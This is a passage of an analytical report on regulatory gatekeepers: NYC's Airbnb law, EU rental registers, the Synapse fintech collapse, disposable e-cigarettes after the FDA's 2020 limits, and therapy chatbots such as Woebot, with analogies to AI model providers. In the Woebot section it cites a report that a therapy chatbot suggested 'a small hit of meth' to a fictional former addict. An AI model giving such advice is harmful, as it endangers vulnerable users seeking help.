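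Some of the disagreement comes from whether the illegal rentals are compared with all rental homes or only with vacant ones. The blogger datastream writes in *What did Banning Airbnbs in NYC Accomplish?* that the city has about a million rent-stabilised flats, roughly 40% of its rental stock, which implies some 2.5 million rental homes. The 18,000 homes that hosts were using illegally are less than 1% of those, so returning all of them would barely move the average rent. But only 1.4% of the city's homes are vacant. At that rate, about 35,000 rental homes are vacant, so another 18,000 would make a large difference to people looking for one. Chaves Fonseca's *Short-Term Rentals and Residential Rents* found no evidence that Santa Monica's ordinance affected long-term rents, even though the ordinance cut Airbnb's whole-home listings there by 60% within two years.

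Some homes that left Airbnb's short-term listings did not go to tenants. Local Law 18 doesn't cover stays of 30 days or more, so a host could keep a flat on Airbnb by raising the minimum stay to 30 days. WIRED found illegal rentals moving to social media and lesser-known websites, and some apparently still on Airbnb. Datastream, a personal blog, also describes hosts shifting across the river to New Jersey, but it is weak evidence of how many did.

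Airbnb asked the city to loosen the law in September 2024 and again in 2025, when it sought more freedom for hosts to rent out their own homes. The restrictions were still "largely intact" in September 2026, according to *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown* in the property newsletter CRE Daily. Uber and Lyft escaped Austin's fingerprint rule by going to the Texas legislature, but that would be harder for Airbnb because New York State law also bans short-term rentals in apartment buildings when the resident is away.

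### Europe's registers

The European Union's short-term rental regulation, which began to apply on 20 May 2026, relies on a registration number for each rental and on computer systems through which websites and national authorities exchange data. *Noi reguli pentru Airbnb și Booking* (Grosereanu, 2026) reports that Romania had not issued any numbers almost six months later. The country's economy ministry confirmed that neither its register nor its data system was working, so websites had no Romanian numbers to check.

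Registration doesn't give a city the power to limit lets either. Rental websites have often challenged such limits in court, which has discouraged some European municipalities from setting any. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a clearer legal basis for limits in areas with housing shortages (*EU wants to help cities get tougher on Airbnb*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The proposal would exempt owners who occasionally rent out their main home.

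The regulation has not visibly reduced the market so far. Guests booked 258.8 million nights through the large websites between April and June 2026, up 5.3% on a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU short-term rental bookings surge by 13.1 million nights in 2026* (2026). Growth was down from about 18% the year before, but the regulation applied for only the last six weeks of the quarter, so it can't explain much of the slowdown.

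### What a gatekeeper must see and refuse

A booking company can enforce a rule like New York's because the transaction passes through its website. It knows which home a guest wants to book, so it can check the host's number against a public register and refuse the booking before taking payment. It also needs a reason to refuse, and a $1,500 fine provides one because it is far more than the company's fee on a typical stay.

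The authorities also need information. Chicago chose registration and a tax instead of a ban. *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation* (Jin, Wagman and Zhong, 2024) compared the city's listings with those in three other cities. Listings fell by 16.4% in two years, but the effect was statistically significant only after the websites began sending the city detailed data.

The check depends on the accuracy of the register, because a website can confirm that a number is valid but not that the host lives in the flat. San Francisco rejects about 30% of applications because the host doesn't appear to live in the home for the required 275 nights a year, according to San Francisco Planning's *Short-Term Rental Regulations*. But hosts can keep renting while they wait for a decision. In autumn 2019 the city had more than 1,000 applications pending, and a few hundred homes were operating as tourist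 lets in the meantime.

Other companies can refuse business in a similar way, such as a bank that holds the money for a financial app or a shop that stocks a talking toy. The provider of a rented AI model can too, though it usually has no public register of approved deployers to check. When deployers run an open-weight model themselves, its provider doesn't receive their requests, so it can't refuse them.

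## Financial apps that operate on a partner bank's licence

A financial app can offer accounts and debit cards without being a bank. A licensed bank, called its partner bank, holds the customers' money and issues the cards, while the app designs the product and finds the customers. This is the closest match outside AI to building a product on a rented model. Partner banks can be poor gatekeepers, even though apps can't operate without them and banks follow strict rules. When Synapse Financial Technologies, a software company that connected about 100 apps to four banks, collapsed in 2024, the banks could not work out whose money they were holding.

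### Who holds the money, the records and the duties

Yotta was a savings app that ran prize draws. Customers got one ticket a day for every $25 in their accounts. Its partner bank was Evolve Bank & Trust, and Synapse's software connected the two. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, later sued Synapse, and the CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) describes how such accounts worked:

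1. A customer signs up in the app. Until mid-2023, Synapse supplied the account agreement on Evolve's behalf.
2. The customer's deposit goes to the bank, which keeps it in a pooled account with other customers' money.
3. Synapse records in its own ledger how much of the pool belongs to each customer.
4. When the customer spends or withdraws money, the app tells Synapse, Synapse instructs the bank, and the bank makes the payment.

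| Firm | Money | Records | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| App (Yotta) | Holds none | The balance each customer sees | Consumer protection law, but no banking licence |
| Middleman (Synapse) | Directs transfers between banks | Each customer's share, and which bank has it | Consumer protection law, but no banking licence |
| Partner bank (Evolve) | Holds the pooled deposits | The pool's total and the payments the bank processes | Banking law, federal supervision and deposit insurance |

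The bank therefore depends on the middleman's records. Suppose the ledger credits three customers with $500, $300 and $200, but the pooled account contains only $700. The bank can see that the account is $300 short, but it can't tell from its own balance whose money is missing.

Synapse made the records harder to keep in 2023, when it began moving customers to a brokerage it owned. A Yotta customer's wages still arrived at Evolve, which also handled card purchases. Synapse then moved the money to the brokerage's pooled accounts at other banks, such as AMG National Trust, and sent outgoing transfers through a third bank, Lineage. It marketed the change as a way to get more deposit insurance by spreading money across several banks.

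### Why apps choose small banks

These apps earn much of their income from card fees. When someone pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the bank that issued the card, and a partner bank can share that fee with the app. The United States caps the fee for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, as PPC Land notes, but not for smaller ones.

The cap is 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, with another cent for banks that qualify for a fraud-prevention adjustment, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II* data page. A qualifying bank can therefore collect up to 24.5 cents (21 + 2.5 + 1) on a $50 purchase. Exempt transactions earned an average of 51 cents in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Average Interchange Fee per Transaction Chart*. That average covers purchases of all sizes, so the fee on $50 may differ, but a small bank earns roughly twice as much as a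 capped one.

If a customer makes twenty such purchases a month, a large bank can collect at most $58.80 a year, while a small bank collects $122.40 at the average exempt fee. For an app with 100,000 customers, the difference is about $6.4 million a year, which the app, the bank and any middleman can divide. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the cap to 17.7 cents on a $50 purchase, which would widen the gap, but it had not finalised the proposal by December 2025.

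Small banks gained this advantage when the cap took effect in late 2011. Until then, large banks earned an average of 51 cents per transaction and exempt banks 44 cents. The large banks' average then fell to 24 cents, while the exempt banks' barely changed. An app with millions of customers can collect the small-bank fee as long as its partner stays under the threshold. This resembles the regulatory arbitrage that Barry and Pollman describe, because the app benefits if the rule and its exemption stay as they are.

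The cap protects shops from high fees and has nothing to do with the safety of deposits. But it gives apps a reason to choose small banks, which may have few staff to oversee the apps. Evolve worked with more than 1,000 financial technology companies and delegated key regulatory responsibilities to middlemen, according to Fintech Business Weekly, an industry newsletter.

### How Synapse failed

Yotta told customers that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured their savings and that "even if Yotta goes away, your money is safe". The FDIC repays depositors when an insured bank fails. It does not cover the failure of an app or a middleman, and none of Synapse's partner banks failed.

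Yotta's managers had doubts that they did not share with customers. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI) quotes their messages in its *Consent Order* (2026). One manager warned of "significant risk" in trusting Synapse to carry out the move to Synapse's brokerage. Yotta still went ahead with the move in October 2023, even though its chief executive wrote that same day that he did not trust Synapse's chief executive.

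The records were already wrong by then. Mikula (2025) reports in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout* that employees of Evolve and Synapse had exchanged emails in November 2022 about discrepancies of hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the CFPB, both companies knew by September 2023 that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have. Each blamed the other. Over several months, Synapse's brokerage moved about $650 million from Evolve to other banks, which made the shortfall harder to trace.

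Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024 and tried to sell its business for $9.7 million. The buyer wanted the shortfall at Evolve settled first, and the sale fell through when Synapse and Evolve couldn't agree. On 11 May Evolve lost access to Synapse's online records and froze customers' accounts. Lineage froze accounts too. People couldn't use their cards, withdraw savings or receive their wages, and some told the CFPB they couldn't pay for rent or food.

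On 24 May the court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the FDIC, as bankruptcy trustee. Synapse dismissed its remaining staff the same day because it had no money, so nobody who understood the ledger still worked there. McWilliams couldn't afford to hire forensic accountants. Her *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* (2024) gave the banks' first estimate that customers were owed about $265 million and the banks held about $180 million, leaving $85 million missing.

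Banking Dive reported that the judge, Martin Barash, called the situation a crisis but was unsure what his court could do, because the missing money belonged to customers and not to Synapse, the middleman. Bankruptcy law gave the court power over Synapse's property, but Synapse had almost none.

### What customers got back

The banks later reported that they had held a higher total, $219 million, for customers in May 2024. *Chapter 11 Trustee's Fourteenth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2025) lists what each bank had paid out.

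| Bank | Pooled customer money held, May 2024 | Paid out by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AMG | $110.3 million | $109.9 million |
| Lineage | $61.8 million | $57.6 million |
| Evolve | $46.9 million | at least $24.6 million, as of December 2024 |
| American Bank | $43,339 | nothing |

These payments came to about $192 million, or 87% of the $219 million the banks held. That percentage doesn't account for the shortfall, which McWilliams put at $65 million to $95 million and thought existed before the bankruptcy. By April 2025 the banks had paid out most of the $219 million, but she had stopped trying to reconcile the accounts because she lacked the funds, according to *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixteenth Status Report* (2025).

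Losses varied greatly between customers. AMG paid the full balances it had on record for users of twelve apps, more than 85,000 people. Many Yotta customers got almost nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that one saver told the court she would receive $500. Another got $1 towards roughly $30,000, according to Banking Dive, and a third had received nothing from savings of about $10,000.

Nobody has publicly established where the missing money went. Evolve Bank & Trust's *Update on Ledger Reconciliation and Release of End User Funds* blames Synapse's ledgers and notes that the other banks declined to join its reconciliation. AMG thinks the main problem is that Evolve held too little. Synapse's former chief executive also blames events at Evolve, but he told the court that Synapse may have mixed customers' money with its own, according to PYMNTS's *Making Sense of For Benefit Accounts (FBOs) and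 FinTech's Future*. All three have a stake in the answer. Yotta sued Evolve, alleging that the bank had misused more than $75 million, but a judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because Yotta had left Synapse out of the suit, as Bloomberg Government reported.

Customers' best hope of recovering their money is a public fund made up of penalties that other companies have paid. The CFPB gained the ability to compensate Synapse's victims from this fund in September 2025, when it won a judgment against the company with a penalty of $1. That November the CFPB allocated $46.2 million, or 49% to 71% of the shortfall McWilliams estimated. But it had not started taking claims by May 2026, according to the DFPI's *Notice to California Yotta Customers* (2026). Mikula calculated that past CFPB cases took an average of 682 days from judgment to first payment. At that pace, the first payments would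 come in late July 2027.

### Making the bank responsible

In June 2023, before Synapse failed, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on banks' dealings with outside companies. Under the guidance, a bank that gives work to another company remains responsible for making sure the work is safe and legal. The bank should investigate a partner before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan for how the relationship might end.

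Guidance does not have the force of law, but regulators can follow it with orders that do. In 2022 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency required Blue Ridge Bank in Virginia to get its approval before adding new app partners. The FDIC issued an order against Lineage in January 2024. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to improve its oversight of partners and barred it from adding new ones without approval. The Federal Reserve based the order on 2023 examinations that found serious weaknesses, and described it as independent of the Synapse bankruptcy. Its examiners had therefore found the weaknesses well before customers lost access to their money, but the order came a month after customers lost access.

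Mikula found that Evolve's auditors gave it clean opinions for every year from 2021 to 2024. Todd Baker, a banking specialist at Columbia University, told him that an ordinary audit isn't designed to catch this kind of risk. The audits were therefore a poor substitute for checking each customer's balance.

In September 2024 the FDIC proposed a more direct remedy, which would have required banks with pooled accounts of this kind to keep records of each customer's share and reconcile them every day. A middleman could still have kept the records, but the bank would have needed continuous access to them, even if the middleman failed. This would have addressed the weakness that left Evolve unable to operate when Synapse's online system went down. The FDIC had not adopted the rule when its leadership changed in January 2025, and by December 2025 Mikula was describing the federal bank regulators'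 agendas as "broadly deregulatory".

In May 2026 California's DFPI also fined the app, Yotta, $1 million for deceiving customers about the risk to their money. At least 18,155 Californians had lost access to a total of at least $28 million, so the fine was less than 4% of that sum, and none of it goes to them. American Banker's *California fines Yotta $1M for deceiving savers* calls the fine a signal to companies "renting FDIC insurance" that regulators can punish the app as well as the bank. But the violation was false advertising, so an app that describes the risk honestly could still leave its customers' money with a middleman that keeps bad records.

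Some apps have become banks or applied to do so, which would put them under the same basic rules as their established competitors. Varo, which had relied on a partner bank, opened its own national bank in 2020. PayPal applied in December 2025 for a charter as an industrial loan company, a type of bank that a commercial business can own. These decisions are weak evidence that Synapse's collapse pushed apps towards stricter rules, because Varo's move came well before the collapse and a bank doesn't have to share its card fees with a partner, which is another reason to become one.

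### Whether banks became stricter and apps went elsewhere

Some partner banks became more selective. American Bank was already winding down its relationship with Synapse before the bankruptcy. Lineage discovered in autumn 2023 that Synapse had moved about $60 million of customers' money into a reserve account meant to secure Synapse's own obligations. Lineage moved the money back and ended the agreement in March 2024. Blue Ridge stopped serving apps. However, Lineage and Blue Ridge were under pressure from regulators, and two of the three cases involve Synapse, which was visibly in trouble, so they don't establish that banks in general screen new apps more carefully.

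Synapse could also replace a bank that withdrew. AMG began accepting deposits from Synapse's brokerage in August 2023, as the dispute with Evolve escalated. In February 2024, a month before Lineage ended its agreement, AMG began processing transfers for four apps. AMG was not obviously a laxer bank, since it later paid out nearly everything it held. But its only customer in the arrangement was Synapse's brokerage, so it had no direct relationship with individual savers and did not track them. In May 2024, AMG held half of the remaining customer money.

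Yotta told customers that it was leaving a single bank for better interest rates and more insurance. These are ordinary commercial reasons, so the move doesn't show that Yotta was looking for weaker oversight. Its customers weren't looking for it either, because they thought they had the same protection as at any other bank. Uber's passengers, by contrast, could know that their driver was not a licensed taxi driver. Yotta's customers had no way to compare the ledgers, so they couldn't leave when the safeguard failed.

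Safeguards weakened at the partner banks, which gained business from the apps and let a middleman keep essential records. This case shows little sign of the feared sequence, in which an established company drops a safeguard to win back customers. Large banks kept track of their depositors even when Yotta offered prizes. But an upstream firm can loosen its controls to attract entrants as customers, even if it never competes with them for users.

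### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A bank has more to lose than an AI provider. It needs a licence and deposit insurance to stay in business, and regulators can restrict its growth or remove it from the market. Examiners inspect it regularly, and at the largest banks they work on site. Model providers also supervise the companies that build on their models, but mostly under terms they write themselves and without examiners who routinely check their enforcement. Evolve's controls failed even though it had examiners and a licence to lose, which is a reason not to expect too much from a provider's promise to supervise its deployers.

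Unlike Evolve, the provider of a rented model can see what a deployer's product is doing without relying on a middleman's ledger, though it may not know who the users are or how old they are.

A financial app that loses its partner bank has to find another licensed bank or get its own licence, whereas an AI deployer that loses its provider can download an open-weight model instead. Making the upstream firm responsible therefore covers every app that offers insured accounts, but only those AI products whose makers choose to keep renting a model.

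## Disposable e-cigarettes after the 2020 flavour limits

An e-cigarette heats a nicotine liquid into a vapour that the user inhales. In January 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates tobacco products, announced a crackdown on the fruit, mint and sweet flavours that teenagers preferred, but it mainly targeted devices with replaceable cartridges. Disposable devices, many of them made in China, then took over the flavoured market. Their makers could sell through thousands of shops without depending on any one of them, unlike Airbnb's hosts, who needed a website, or Yotta, which needed a bank.

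### Juul grows while the FDA waits

A 2009 law requires companies to get the FDA's authorisation before selling any tobacco product that was not on the American market in February 2007. The company must show that the product is appropriate for protecting public health, counting both the smokers who might switch to it and the people who might take up nicotine. The FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016 but put off enforcing it. Companies already selling e-cigarettes had two years to apply, and in 2017 the agency moved the deadline to August 2022. It wanted to encourage products less harmful than cigarettes, and surveys at the time showed fewer teenagers vaping, according to the FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Other Deemed Products* (2020).

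The American startup Juul grew quickly during the delay. Its device fitted in a closed hand, needed no settings and took cartridges in flavours such as mango and mint. By October 2019 the leading brand had about 70% of the market. The share of high-school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019. Unlike Uber, Juul didn't have to defy regulators to grow, because the FDA had postponed its own rule. A federal court threw out the postponement in May 2019 and eventually set an application deadline of September 2020.

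### A limit on one kind of device

From 6 February 2020, the FDA prioritised removing cartridges in every flavour except tobacco and menthol. A footnote to its definition of a cartridge excluded "completely self-contained, disposable products". The tobacco researcher Glantz (2020) pointed out at the time, in *FDA announces enforcement plan for some flavored e-cigs; local action remains key*, that all e-cigarettes then on sale, including disposables, were still illegal without authorisation. The FDA could also pursue disposables that companies marketed to children. But it admitted that it couldn't act against every illegal product, so sellers of other flavoured disposables faced less risk of enforcement.

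The FDA kept the scope narrow partly because surveys showed that teenagers overwhelmingly used cartridges, which mostly came from large manufacturers. It also wanted to spare small vape shops and keep some products available to adults who were giving up cigarettes. However, the surveys recorded what teenagers used while flavoured cartridges were on sale, so they were a poor guide to what teenagers would use afterwards. Some commenters had warned the FDA that young people would move to whichever flavours remained. The agency added mint to its list of priorities but still left out menthol.

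Shops stopped selling fruit and mint cartridges soon after the 2020 limits, according to *E-cigarette Unit Sales by Product and Flavor Type, and Top-Selling Brands* (Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues, 2023). Menthol rose from 40.0% of cartridge sales in January 2020 to 62.2% in December 2022. By then, mint, fruit and other sweet flavours made up about 91% of disposable e-cigarette sales.

The table adds figures from *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type* (Ali, Diaz and colleagues, 2020), from the CDC Foundation (2024), a charity that supports the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and from *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026). The series aren't exactly continuous, and the last row measures dollars while the others measure units, so the table doesn't show that disposables have declined since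 2024.

| Date | Cartridges | Disposables | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 89.4% | 10.3% | Ali, Diaz and colleagues |
| May 2020 | 80.2% | 19.8% | Ali, Diaz and colleagues |
| January 2020 | 75.2% | 24.7% | Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues |
| December 2022 | 48.0% | 51.8% | Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues |
| June 2024 | not given | 58.1% | CDC Foundation |
| December 2025 (dollars) | 56.8% | 41.7% | Schoute and colleagues |

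Disposables were already gaining share in August 2019, five months before the FDA's announcement, so the policy did not start the shift. Juul had stopped selling its fruit and mint flavours by late 2019, which gave disposables a chance to grow before the FDA acted.

Market share also exaggerates what cartridge makers lost. Total sales rose from 15.5 million to 22.7 million units per four weeks between January 2020 and December 2022. Based on the shares in the table, cartridge sales fell from about 11.7 million units to 10.9 million, while disposable sales rose from 3.8 million to 11.8 million. Disposables therefore mostly added to total sales, although cartridge makers might have captured some of that growth if they had been able to keep their flavours. Vuse, another cartridge brand, also overtook Juul as the best-selling brand.

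### Puff Bar and synthetic nicotine

Puff Bar was the first disposable brand to benefit from the limits on a large scale. It stopped American sales in July 2020, the month the FDA ordered it to withdraw its products, but returned in early 2021 with synthetic nicotine. The law defined a tobacco product as one "made or derived from tobacco", so the company could argue that the FDA no longer had authority over its products. This was regulatory arbitrage, since customers got much the same product as before.

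In March 2022 Congress extended the FDA's authority to nicotine from any source. That closed the legal gap, but disposables stayed on sale. Puff Bar was still the brand students used most that year, and by December another disposable from China, Elf Bar, was the third best-selling e-cigarette in the country. Some Chinese makers may now be trying to avoid regulation again by using 6-methylnicotine, a chemical related to nicotine that the 2022 law may not cover. The evidence for this is thin and comes from a former American official's warning in Epoch Times' *中國製電子煙銷美 美前官員籲查扣* (2026).

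### How much of the market is unauthorised

Three estimates of the unauthorised share of American sales range from about 70% to 86%, and each comes from an organisation with a position on vaping.

| Estimate | Unauthorised share | Who produced or paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 86.3% | Truth Initiative, an anti-tobacco group |
| December 2025 | 69.4% | CDC Foundation, with money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, which funds anti-tobacco work |
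| November 2026 | about 70% | British American Tobacco, which sells authorised e-cigarettes |

The first figure comes from Truth Initiative's *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal*, the second from Schoute and colleagues, and the third from AsiaOne's *Authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes in the US* (2026). The FDA authorised more products between the 86% and 69% estimates, including some Juul products that were already in shops, so the drop doesn't mean that a fifth of the illegal products disappeared. Schoute and colleagues counted probable matches to authorised products as authorised. Without those matches, their estimate would be 77.5%.

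The total is also a poor measure of Chinese disposables' share of the market. In December 2025 unauthorised disposables made up 40.7% of all dollar sales, and unauthorised cartridges another 28.4%. Most of those cartridges were probably menthol, and some probably came from established companies whose applications were still in dispute. But the figures leave out vape shops and online sellers, where the unauthorised share may be higher.

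### Letters, fines and seizures

The FDA usually starts by threatening further action in a warning letter. Letters worked on eBay, which removed listings in 2018 after the agency raised concerns, but they did less to stop shops. Between August 2016 and the start of 2020, the FDA sent retailers more than 10,000 letters about sales to minors and began more than 1,400 cases seeking fines, while youth vaping rose sharply. The agency also sent letters to Puff Bar's importers, distributors and retailers, and in 2023 it began seeking fines from shops that sold Elf Bar. By June 2024, a newer Chinese brand, Geek Bar, had entered the national top ten.

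Seizures cost sellers more because they lose the goods. The largest operation, in 2025, seized e-cigarettes worth $86.5 million, according to the FDA (2026). That is about 1% of a year's unauthorised sales, which British American Tobacco puts at £7 billion. Seizures and new tariffs on Chinese goods reduced supply in early 2025, but imports later recovered. Smugglers can also disguise shipments. The Irish Times' *European market ‘flooded’ with unsafe vapes, EU anti-fraud chief says* (2026) reported that European investigators seized 94 million vaping products in a crackdown that found vapes labelled as toys, earphones and shoes.

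Manufacturers have started to avoid the border. On 30 October 2026, police and federal agents raided a site in Chino, California, and found about 850,000 vapes and components, including Geek Bar products. According to a report carried by AsiaOne, the code on one finished box led to Geek Bar's own website, which confirmed that the product was genuine. Even so, British American Tobacco and Altria, which makes Marlboro cigarettes, said in 2026 that tougher enforcement was affecting the market, and British American Tobacco credited it with higher sales.

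Several states, including Louisiana and Wisconsin, publish lists of the e-cigarettes that shops may sell. A list works like New York's register of Airbnb hosts, because a shopkeeper or inspector can check a product against it without understanding federal law. Schoute and colleagues say that shops otherwise have trouble telling which products are legal. The national sales figures don't separate states with lists from states without them, so it is unclear how much the lists have achieved.

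The evidence is better for broad state flavour bans, which cover disposables too. California's ban cut the nicotine sold in e-cigarettes by 37% per person in its first 18 months, and cigarette sales fell by 10.6%, according to the CDC Foundation's *New Study Shows E-Cigarette and Cigarette Sales in California Have Declined*. These figures come from shop scanners, so they may miss customers who switched to other sellers.

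### One large firm or thousands of products

In September 2018 the FDA wrote to just five manufacturers, asking how they would keep their products from minors. All five sold openly in the United States and needed the agency's permission to continue. They proposed measures such as test purchases and penalties for shops that sold to children. A large company like Juul has a valuable brand, investors and a pending application, so the FDA can threaten something the company wants to keep.

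The disposable market has no company like that. Shops sold 6,957 different e-cigarette products in the six months to March 2026 (Gromov, *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation’s Monitoring Tobacco Project*, 2026). That figure counts each pack size as a separate product, but it is still far above the 45 products the FDA had authorised by May (Regulatory Oversight, *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy*, 2026). If officials remove one brand, a distributor can order another.

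Foreign factories are also hard to regulate. American manufacturers must register with the FDA and list their products, but foreign ones don't have to until the agency writes a rule requiring it. The FDA proposed that rule only in June 2026, saying it would help inspectors and "level the playing field for American businesses". Registration would still depend on makers coming forward or officials finding them. Fining a company with no American assets is difficult, so officials mostly act against importers, distributors and shops. The maker of a Chinese open-weight model would be similarly difficult to fine. In September 2026 Republican senators urged President Trump to bring up the illicit vape trade with China's president (Rowe, 2026, *Senate Republicans urge Trump to press Xi over illicit Chinese vapes*).

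### Youth vaping fell anyway

Youth vaping, measured in the National Youth Tobacco Survey by whether students used an e-cigarette in the past 30 days, fell by about three-quarters from its 2019 level. If teenagers had simply moved from Juul to disposables, it should have stayed near that level.

| Year | High-school students | Middle- and high-school students together |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 11.7% | |
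| 2018 | 20.8% | |
| 2019 | 27.5% | 20% |
| 2022 | 14.1% | |
| 2023 | 10.0% | |
| 2024 | 7.8% | 6% |
| 2025 | | 5.2% |

The high school figures up to 2019 come from the FDA, and the 2022 figure comes from Ali, Seidenberg and colleagues. Those for 2023 and 2024 come from *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, by Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues. The combined figures for 2019 and 2024 come from Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*, and the combined figure for 2025 comes from the FDA's *National Youth Tobacco Survey* page. The survey moved from paper to computers in 2019, so the size of that year's jump is uncertain, but the later fall is too large for a change of format to explain.

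The number of students who vaped fell from more than 5 million in 2019 to roughly 1.45 million in 2025. Students did not return to cigarettes, and only 1.4% smoked in 2025. Disposables remain the main device for 66.3% of young users, or about 3.4% of all students. Makers of disposables won much of the flavoured market, but youth vaping did not return to its level in the Juul years.

Several things could explain the fall. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, the pandemic closed schools, and states added their own restrictions. Removing Juul's flavours may also have helped, even though disposables offered similar ones. The survey can't separate these causes, but it shows that the harm a rule targets can decline even when many products escape the rule.

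That doesn't show whether total harm fell. The amount of nicotine sold in e-cigarettes has risen 249% since 2020, according to Truth Initiative figures in Tobacco Reporter's *Truth Initiative Report Says Industry Targeting Youth*. If the buyers are mostly adults who would otherwise smoke, the increase could be good for public health, because most researchers consider e-cigarettes much less harmful than cigarettes. But nobody has reviewed the ingredients of most unauthorised devices, so some may carry risks that authorised ones don't.

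### Looser rules for the established companies

In May 2026 the FDA replaced the 2020 policy with *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), under which it generally won't pursue a product whose application has reached scientific review. Flavoured products qualify if the application contains enough data on their effects, but products that resemble toys or use cartoon characters generally don't. That month the FDA also authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, in mango and blueberry, after its reviewers decided that digital age checks made them unlikely to attract children.

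Established companies had pointed to their competitors when asking for relief. A Juul vice-president said that flavoured products were already on sale and that the choice was whether they should be "regulated and responsibly marketed", Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials*. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds, a cigarette maker owned by British American Tobacco, challenged the authorisation rule itself in court in September. They complained that late decisions held back their products while illegal Chinese ones flooded the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

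This comes close to the last step of the feared sequence, except that the incumbents needed the regulator to lift the restriction. The FDA was also under political pressure. Trump had promised to "save" vaping, and tobacco companies had given millions of dollars to his political causes. In August 2026 a federal appeals court also overturned the FDA's refusal of more than 1.2 million flavoured products, finding that the agency had imposed its standard unlawfully (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*).

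The new policy favours large companies because few applications reach scientific review without expensive studies of smokers who switch to e-cigarettes. Small importers fear that the policy will push them out of the market. Most of their products were already illegal and still are, so their losses depend on whether the FDA can get those products off the shelves.

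## Therapy chatbots: Woebot's closure and the Illinois ban

A therapy chatbot is a program that holds conversations meant to relieve problems such as anxiety or depression. The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to treat a psychiatric disorder. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, pursued FDA authorisation and closed its app in 2025 without getting it. By then many people were taking the same problems to ChatGPT, OpenAI's general chatbot, which needs no authorisation because OpenAI doesn't sell it as a treatment. Unlike Uber and Airbnb, which as startups escaped rules their established rivals followed, Woebot worked under tighter limits than some of the largest AI companies.

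### A chatbot with a script

Alison Darcy, a clinical psychologist, founded Woebot Health, which launched its chatbot on Facebook Messenger in 2017. Clinicians wrote the replies in advance. The conversations drew on established treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts, according to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Woebot*.

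A script is a strong safeguard because it keeps a chatbot from inventing dangerous advice, as one that generates its own text can. Woebot, which was scripted, could still misread a message and give the wrong reply. A press release by the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR, 2025) cites a news report in which a therapy chatbot suggested "a small hit of meth" to a fictional user who had once been addicted to drugs.

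Woebot also had more research behind it than most apps. Slides from Woebot Health cite a peer-reviewed study of 36,070 users and a randomised trial that tracked new mothers' depression scores over six weeks. The company says in the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* that users form a bond with the chatbot comparable to that between patients and human therapists. This is the company's own summary, and a strong bond doesn't show that users recover.

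In 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's treatment for postpartum depression, WB001, a breakthrough designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation gives a company more help from FDA reviewers but doesn't authorise it to sell the treatment. The app shut down on 30 June 2025. *the woebot obituary*, a blog post, reports that by then about 1.5 million people had used Woebot and investors had put in $124 million.

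### Why Woebot closed

Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025), published by the health news outlet STAT. The company had this problem before it tried to add generative AI, which writes its own replies. Adding it raised a second problem, because the FDA had given no guidance on how to test treatments built on language models.

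The FDA's requirements can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't force the app to close. The non-prescription app had been available for eight years, even though the FDA had never evaluated or cleared Woebot's products for adults, teenagers and new mothers. The company probably needed authorisation to sell a prescription treatment that insurers would pay for.

Woebot might not have made money even with authorisation. In 2017, Pear Therapeutics became the first company to get a prescription app cleared, but it announced its bankruptcy in 2023. It had priced its apps at more than $1,000 and struggled to find a lasting way to get them paid for, according to Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026). Weak retention may also have contributed to Woebot's closure. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth College, told an FDA committee that digital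 mental-health tools often fail because people don't keep using them. Woebot's 1.5 million users include everyone who tried it, so the number doesn't show how many stayed or whether the app earned anything.

Darcy's second reason is better supported than her first. The FDA has cleared four psychiatric software treatments since 2024, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), so a company with conventional software and enough money can get clearance. But none of the four uses generative AI. A company that wanted to replace its script with a language model and still call the product a treatment had no precedent to follow.

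There is no good evidence that users left Woebot for less restricted chatbots, the third step of the feared sequence. But Darcy's next move resembles the fourth step. Aguilar reported that Darcy kept a team of nine to build a new product that would avoid the FDA. She was responding to the regulator more than to any named competitor, but a company known for accepting medical regulation still decided to work outside it.

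### The same conversation under a different label

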